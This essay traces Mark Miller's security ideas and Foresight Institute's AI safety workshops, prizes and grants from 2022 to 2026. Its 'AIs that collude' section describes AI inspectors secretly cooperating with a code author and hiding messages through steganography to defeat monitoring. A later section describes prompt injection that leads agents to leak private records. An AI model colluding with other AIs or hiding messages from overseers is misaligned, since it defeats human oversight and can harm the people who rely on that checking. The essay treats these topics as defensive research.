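*2024 AGI*, Foresight Institute's web page for the 2024 workshop, lists Duettmann as host and only chair and lists no role for Miller. Agoric's chief executive, Dean Tribble, spoke about smart contracts and AI. The program kept the earlier themes of cryptography and security and added "multipolar scenarios" to the title. A multipolar world has many powerful AI systems or groups, none able to dominate the rest, so the agenda still included Miller's central idea.

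Few of the projects visibly continued, and the prize is the clearest example of one that did. Duettmann and King wrote that some of the 2022 proposals were under development but did not say which. The 2023 workshop's organizers intended to review its projects the following year, but none of the eight recordings from 2024 appears from its title to be about a winning proposal. Collusion did become one of the topics in the grant program that Foresight announced at the 2023 workshop.

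### AIs that collude

Collusion among AIs means that they work together against human interests. It is a serious problem for Miller because his approach relies on AIs to check one another. Suppose one AI writes a company's software and three others inspect it for sabotage. If each inspector misses one hidden flaw in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same flaw only once in a thousand times:

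0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the inspectors are secretly cooperating with the author, the flaw gets through every time, and adding more inspectors of the same kind won't help. Collective security has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it needs AIs that can combine against a rogue, and they can also do this against people.

Object capabilities offer some protection. Two programs can't communicate unless references connect them, so a designer can cut off direct contact between the inspectors and the author. But the inspectors have to read the code, and the author could use steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary material, such as its choice of variable names. Foresight Institute describes a later talk by a researcher who had helped to solve a problem in perfectly secure steganography that was more than 25 years old. The speaker expected perfect stealth by AI agents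 to become AI safety's biggest concern, and asked how to design systems in which undetectable actions can't do unacceptable damage. Miller has a partial answer, since the principle of least authority limits damage whether or not anyone notices the attack.

The 2023 working group wanted to catalog the ways AIs could collude and to run simulations to find out which rules encourage collusion. It identified private channels and lasting identities as conditions worth examining. Its suggested remedies included regularly replacing some agents and adding others to maintain competition. These remedies are hard to combine with the rest of Miller's scheme. An agent can't build a reputation without a lasting identity, and reputation is one of his main reasons to expect good behavior. Much of the cryptography at the workshops was also meant to keep communication private. The group warned that tools for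 detecting collusion could also be used for surveillance, and that blocking collusion might block cooperation people want.

According to a transcript of Foresight's 2024 Vision Weekend, Miller said that safety would ultimately come from having many kinds of mind, each with peculiar goals and each in a minority. Each would then have to work out how to get what it wants in a world full of others. Variety probably makes a secret agreement harder to reach, and the working group also saw advantages in giving agents different goals. But a million AIs running on copies of two or three models would lack that variety.

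### The Norm Hardy Prize

In 2022, a working group of Miller, Duettmann, Tribble and three others proposed an annual award for usable security, meaning design that lets ordinary users understand and control what they authorize. The award would honor Hardy, who had described the confused deputy. The group asked for $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for expenses, and said the award would succeed if widely used systems adopted the winners' designs. The Foresight Institute now offers $10,000 annually, according to its *Norm Hardy Prize* web page, for work such as making the secure way to do something the easy way.

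At Vision Weekend, Miller called this "an alignment problem in the small". He described the problem in the large as philosophers writing down what benefits all of mankind, which he said he did not believe in at all. The small version concerns one person making one decision. If a photo program asks for access to "your files", the owner might click yes just to edit one picture. A computer that enforces permissions perfectly would then do exactly what the owner authorized, which is far more than the owner meant. A better design would work like the text editor in a capability system, where choosing a file grants access to it, so the owner has no separate question to misunderstand.

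The phrase fits the model of requests that Miller had developed with Bill Tulloh. In *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, Miller and Tulloh (2017) ask why someone who makes a request should expect the result to match their wishes, and they look for answers that apply to programs, organizations and economies. A click on a button is also a request, but they note that people who study user interfaces generally assume the software is benign and free of bugs, so the main danger is a confused user. Nobody can assume this of an advanced AI, and a clear permission screen does not protect a user from an assistant that lies about what it is going to do.

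The 2023 prize went to Covid Watch, a group that designed a contact-tracing system early in the pandemic. Foresight Institute (2024) explains that each phone broadcasts random-looking codes to nearby phones and records the codes it receives. People who test positive can publish the codes they recently sent. Other phones download that list and check for matches, so people learn that they were exposed without any central authority learning whom they met. Covid Watch shared its design with Apple in March 2020, and in April Apple and Google announced a decentralized system that about 100 million people later used. This is impressive by the proposal's own test, although the timing alone does not prove that Apple took the idea from Covid Watch, and the success came years before the prize.

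Serge Egelman, Alisa Frik, Conor Gilsenan and Eyal Peer won the prize in 2024 for online experiments on why people put off security tasks. According to Foresight Institute (2024), they studied people's willingness to change a compromised password and to turn on automatic updates, backups and two-factor authentication. Some participants could postpone the task by promising to do it later or asking for a reminder. In the password experiments, this option considerably increased the share of people willing to change their password eventually, without reducing the share who changed it at once. Most of those who promised to do it later or asked for a reminder followed through, and reminding people of their commitment raised the number further. Prompts tailored to a person's traits and way of making decisions had up to four times the added effect of identical prompts for everyone. For example, if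 a standard prompt persuaded five extra people in a hundred, a tailored one might persuade up to twenty.

The 2025 award recognized a label for smart home devices that tells buyers about security updates, authentication and the handling of their data. Foresight Institute (2026) announced Pardis Emami-Naeini of Duke University as the winner on 29 January 2026. Another version of the announcement, Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2025*, also lists Lorrie Faith Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal of Carnegie Mellon University. Their research informed the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a labeling program for connected devices.

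All three awards went to useful work, but none of it involves a capability system or people's decisions about what an AI agent may do. The prize has rewarded work on better choices about phones, passwords and household gadgets. Most of these devices run on the kind of software that Miller calls insecurable. As of October 2026, Foresight had listed no winner for that year, though it announced the earlier awards in December or January.

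## Foresight's AI safety funding and Miller's security claims, 2023 to 2026

The grant program that Foresight announced at its 2023 workshop started that August. Foresight Institute credits Duettmann with initiating it and says that a recurring donation supplied about $1 million a year. Foresight Institute expected to spend $1 million to $1.2 million a year on three areas that it considered underexplored:

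- neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software), to produce software minds that share human values;
- computer security and cryptography for AI systems;
- simulations and game theory for worlds with many AIs, to find ways of avoiding collusion and encouraging cooperation.

The first ten grants came to $440,000, an average of $44,000 each. Foresight thought another twelve applications deserved support but could not afford them.

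Foresight Institute describes seven early projects in posts from 2024. Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas built benchmarks for groups of AI agents, and a biologically inspired training method did significantly better than industry standards on seven of the benchmarks. Harriet Farlow studied how likely attacks on AI systems are, because earlier research had mostly focused on how bad they would be. Abhinav Singh ran training in which companies practiced defending their language models against simulated attacks. Another grant paid for software to run a role-playing game about AI strategy. Judging by Foresight's descriptions, none of the seven projects used object capabilities.

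The program came closest to Miller's work in January 2025. The security section of Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invites work on "POLA, SeL4-inspired systems, hardened hardware". Miller and his coauthors had argued for POLA (the principle of least authority) and seL4 in 2017, and had named hardware as their main remaining worry. By January 2025 the program's budget had grown to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, and Foresight had added a fourth area, automated research and forecasting. It refused to fund general alignment research, on the grounds that many other funders already did.

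Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), from May, no longer mentions Miller's usual examples. Its security area covers automated attacks that look for weaknesses, formal verification, cryptographic tools for coordination, and private or decentralized computing. The subject had not changed much, since formal verification produced seL4's proof.

### From grants to hubs

To mark its 40th anniversary, Foresight Institute announced two "AI Nodes", hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, desks and computing power. It planned to open them in early 2026, according to its *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. In June, Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* listed a budget of about $3 million a year for seven areas, with typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The areas still included security and cooperative AI. Foresight had added longevity research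 and molecular nanotechnology, and projects in those two fields did not have to meet the AI safety criteria. Foresight therefore had less money for more subjects, although it gave larger grants to those related to safety.

The next round closed on 31 October 2026. For that round, a later version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* raises the usual minimum grant to $30,000 and requires grantees to release their code, data and results as open source, which Foresight had previously only preferred. The call has three parts: local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science.

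Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* says five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from them may expose their data or face steep price increases, and could lose access if the owner or a government found a better use for the machines. Foresight wants a computer cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, and suggests that owners could cover some of the cost by selling idle computing time. It concedes that open computing can be dangerous but thinks centralization has its own risks.

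Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* asks for "decentralized alignment", which means aligning very capable AIs without relying on one central authority. Agents would monitor and cross-check one another, under checks and balances that no single party controls. Miller has argued for something very similar since 2017, but Foresight doesn't mention him here. It credits a research map by the Institute for Decentralized AI and a series of essays on boundaries by the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

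Critch's boundaries include cell membranes and the limits of communities and computer systems. Agents agree on which boundaries to respect instead of combining everyone's preferences into one goal. These boundaries can serve as Schelling points, choices that parties settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Suppose two AIs each control a data center, and neither will enter the other's without permission. Either can refuse a proposed deal and keep what it has, so a deal goes ahead only if both expect to gain. This approach leads to the same Pareto-preferred changes as Miller's voluntary exchange and has the same weakness, since an AI strong enough to cross a boundary safely may have no reason to respect it.

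### The grants to Miller and Heiser

Foresight's October 2026 page lists Miller, under Agoric, among the people it has previously funded, along with Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of the creators of seL4. The page doesn't give a date, amount or purpose for either grant. The program's grants usually ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000 in 2025, which is too wide a range to help much in estimating either amount.

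The June list has neither name but includes Kris Kowal of the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation. CoinDesk's *Dean Tribble* (2023), a conference biography, describes Tribble, Agoric's chief executive, as a director of both that foundation and Foresight. Foresight doesn't say whether Kowal's grant was connected to Miller's.

Miller is a Foresight senior fellow, and the head of his company was on Foresight's board in 2023. A grant to someone with these ties is weaker evidence that his ideas persuaded reviewers than a grant to a stranger would be. The ties don't imply that anything improper happened, since Foresight requires successful applicants to confirm their connections to the institute and sends strong proposals to technical advisors. Heiser's grant is better evidence of interest in seL4, but its purpose isn't stated, so it could have paid for something else.

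### Miller's influence and its limits

The most direct evidence of Miller's influence comes from Duettmann, who introduced him at Vision Weekend 2024 in a session that Foresight recorded. She called him "really influential at driving many of the ideas that we believe in". At the end she told the audience that Foresight was supporting "these ideas" through the Norm Hardy Prize and its AI grants for security, among other things. Duettmann had started the grant program and was well placed to know where its ideas came from, although people tend to be generous when they introduce a coauthor.

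The wording of the calls also suggests Miller's influence. In its 2023 description of the program, Foresight asks for scenarios that encourage "pareto-preferred" dynamics, an unusual phrase that Miller, Peterson and Duettmann had used in 2017. It also asks for work on principal-agent problems, the subject of Miller's paper with Tulloh. On its *Secure AI* page, Foresight says it aims to improve cooperation "across humans and ultimately AIs", which could also summarize *Gaming the Future*. Least authority and seL4 are weaker evidence, because many security researchers who have never worked with Miller recommend them too.

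Shared wording can't distinguish Miller's contribution from his coauthors'. Drexler cowrote the 1988 papers, and Peterson and Duettmann cowrote everything from 2017 on. Foresight attributes its interest in security partly to its "historically strong community" in the field and to Duettmann's annual strategy workshops, which turned toward security and cryptography in 2020. Miller belonged to that community, but so did Tribble and others.

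Some parts of the program have a different origin. Foresight's *III. AI-first science* traces the institute's nanotechnology funding to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which paired nanotechnology with AI that would design the machines. Foresight introduces local computing by recalling that Peterson coined the term "open source software" in 1998. Selling a home computer's idle time is close to what Miller and Drexler proposed in the 1980s, but Foresight doesn't make the connection. It credits the economist Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for AI insurance, another topic in the 2026 call.

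Brain emulation has been part of the program from the beginning, with no evident link to Miller. Foresight argues that a mind copied from a human brain might be easier to understand and align than other AI, and might be able to compete with AGI. Such minds would add to the variety that Miller wants, but that doesn't show that he influenced the work. Foresight's interest in replacing aging tissue and in biostasis (preserving organs or whole people until medicine can help them) is also compatible with his views without being evidence of his influence.

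Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, reached similar conclusions in his November 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He argued for speeding up defensive and decentralized technologies, a position he called d/acc. The essay appeared three months after the grants began, so it can't have inspired the original three areas. Duettmann sent it to Miller, who thanked her onstage, called it wonderful and said it described the mission Foresight had followed from the start. Duettmann noted that Buterin favored many of the technologies in *Gaming the Future* and said she was planning an event for d/acc projects in 2025. The essay gave Foresight a popular name for views it already held, and it may have influenced the later calls.

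### Attackers, defenders and secrets

During part of the Vision Weekend session, Miller discussed who wins when attackers and defenders both improve. He thinks it depends on what the defenders are using. In Foresight Institute's recording, he objects to the common belief that nobody can build a secure computer and that people can only manage the insecurity.

Miller said that attackers have the advantage on the software civilization currently runs on. He claimed that machine learning and automated code analysis were already well past the level needed to bring civilization down through flaws in that software. He thinks defenders have the advantage with seL4. Proving seL4 correct took much more work than writing it, but he said that as far as anyone knows, the program has no flaws.

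He gave cryptography as the other case in which defenders win, and called their advantage exponential. If an attacker can only guess, each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possibilities and adds very little to the owner's work. A 128-bit key has

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible values, and a machine trying a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through them all. The calculation changes completely if someone finds a shortcut. A method that reduced the search to 2⁶⁰ steps would let the same machine finish in about 13 days. seL4's defenders have a proof about the program, whereas cryptography's defenders mostly rely on the fact that many capable people have looked for shortcuts and failed. Miller himself cited its "excellent track record", which is a good reason for confidence but not a proof.

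Miller also said he wanted to "pick a fight" with speakers who relied on keeping dangerous ideas secret. He accepted that secrecy can help for a short time. But he argued that if producing a dangerous idea takes only problem-solving ability, people can get it from an open AI model, which runs outside the controls that companies put on their own products. He thought a lasting solution has to work even when the information is public.

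Miller's model was the cypherpunks, programmers who spread strong encryption in the 1990s against the wishes of the US intelligence agencies. They published their code and got people to use it, until governments had to accept it as one of the "facts on the ground". Miller wants developers to do the same with smart contracts and open AI models. He then argued that safety can come from having many kinds of mind.

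The analogy between encryption and open AI models is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread helped defenders, while attackers can use an open AI model to find flaws as easily as defenders can. Miller answers that software should not have these flaws, but replacing the world's software would take far longer than releasing a model.

### The evidence from 2026

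The best evidence on attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

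This result supports Miller's claim that attackers have the advantage on ordinary software. But the institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intruder, and a real attacker would have to find another way to get that access. The result shows what the models can do under favorable conditions, but not how likely an attack on a typical business is to succeed.

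Real attacks look less dramatic. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

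Miller was right that controls on the leading companies' models would not reach everyone. The finding about good practice is harder to reconcile with his description of the world's software as hopeless. If ordinary precautions stop nearly every attack, most victims need to install updates and manage passwords before they need a new operating system. However, the agency could count only the attacks it had seen, and criminals have little reason to use an expensive new method while an old one works. The situation could change quickly if open models became as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

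Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December 2026. The companies had used AI to find cryptographic weaknesses and had told the US government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

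AI is now finding weaknesses in cryptography that people had missed, which is a reason to be less sure that defenders have a permanent advantage there. How much less sure depends on which systems are affected and how badly. Defenders keep their general advantage after a flaw is found in one method if a sound method can replace it.

The companies' response is also the kind of secrecy that Miller considers useful only briefly, and it is too recent to show how long it will work. The secret needs to last until people have replaced the weak systems. If the replacement takes five years and another laboratory finds the same weakness after two, attackers have three years to use it. Even brief secrecy can help a lot when the repair is quick, as it often is for a single flaw in a program.

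None of this evidence tests Miller's claim about seL4. A test would need to have a leading model attack a complete system built on seL4, including its hardware and the people who run it. The evidence also doesn't show whether many kinds of AI would keep one another in check, because the institute tested individual models against a network, and the attacks in the agency's report came from people using AI as a tool.

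### Object capabilities for AI agents

Some researchers are now applying object capabilities directly to AI. In *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address AI agents that act through tools such as email and databases, and that may leak private information or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. They have the agent write a program for each task instead of calling its tools directly. The program is in a version of the language Scala that treats access to each tool as a capability and tracks which parts of the code can use it.

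Suppose an agent has to summarize confidential medical records and also send an email about a meeting. The part of the program that reads the records has no capability for email or the internet. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to write code in that part that sends the records to a stranger, the compiler rejects the program before it runs, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

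In experiments, agents could write such code without performing significantly worse on their tasks, and the language reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects. These results are the most direct support so far for applying Miller's approach to AI agents, and they are evidence against the worry that the restrictions would make agents much less useful. Like other limits on access, the language can't stop an agent from giving the wrong time or lying if it has permission to email a colleague about the meeting. Miller is not one of the five authors, who all work at EPFL, a Swiss technical university.
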